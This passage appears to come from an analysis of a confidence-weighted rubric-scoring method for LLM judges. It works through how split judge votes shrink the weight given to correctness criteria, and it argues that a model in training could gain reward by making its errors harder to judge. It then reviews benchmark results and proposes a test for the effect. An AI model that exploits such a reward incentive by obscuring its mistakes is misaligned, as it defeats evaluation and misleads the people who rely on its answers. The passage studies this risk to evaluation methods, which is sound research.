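A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1, whether it is right or wrong. If 80% of the earlier verdicts were unanimous and correct, a five-to-one verdict gets about 0.2. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for format, and the judge's votes are unanimous on format but split five to one on correctness. Correctness then gets 9% of the total weight (0.2/2.2) instead of a third. A well-formatted answer that the judge correctly marks as false by five votes to one would score 0.91, compared with 0.67 under equal weights. It would also score 0.67 if the judge's votes were unanimous that it was false, so a model in training could gain by making its errors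 harder to judge.

The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only holds on average over all criteria. Under the guarantee, the probability that a verdict is correct but gets an unscaled weight of α or less is at most α. If a tenth of the criteria were factual, every correct verdict on them could have an unscaled weight below 0.1 without breaking the guarantee.

The published results do not show such a shift. On RubricBench, whose pairs contain misleading surface features, the method raised the accuracy of three judges by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Models trained with these weights also did better than models trained with equal weights on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test where good formatting can't make a wrong answer correct. Qwen3 8B answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.1% with equal weights, and GLM 4 9B answered 50.0%,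 compared with 33.3%.

One likely reason is that judges aren't consistently more confident about text-only criteria than about grounded ones. In Pan and colleagues' example, the uncertain verdict is about empathetic tone, which a judge can assess from the text alone. When a judge has the relevant fact, either from memory or from the criterion, its verdicts on correctness may be unanimous. The shift is most likely when a rubric pairs vague accuracy criteria with simple format checks and the judge lacks subject knowledge. Researchers could measure the shift directly by planting false claims in well-formatted answers and comparing the weights that the method gives to the correctness and format verdicts.
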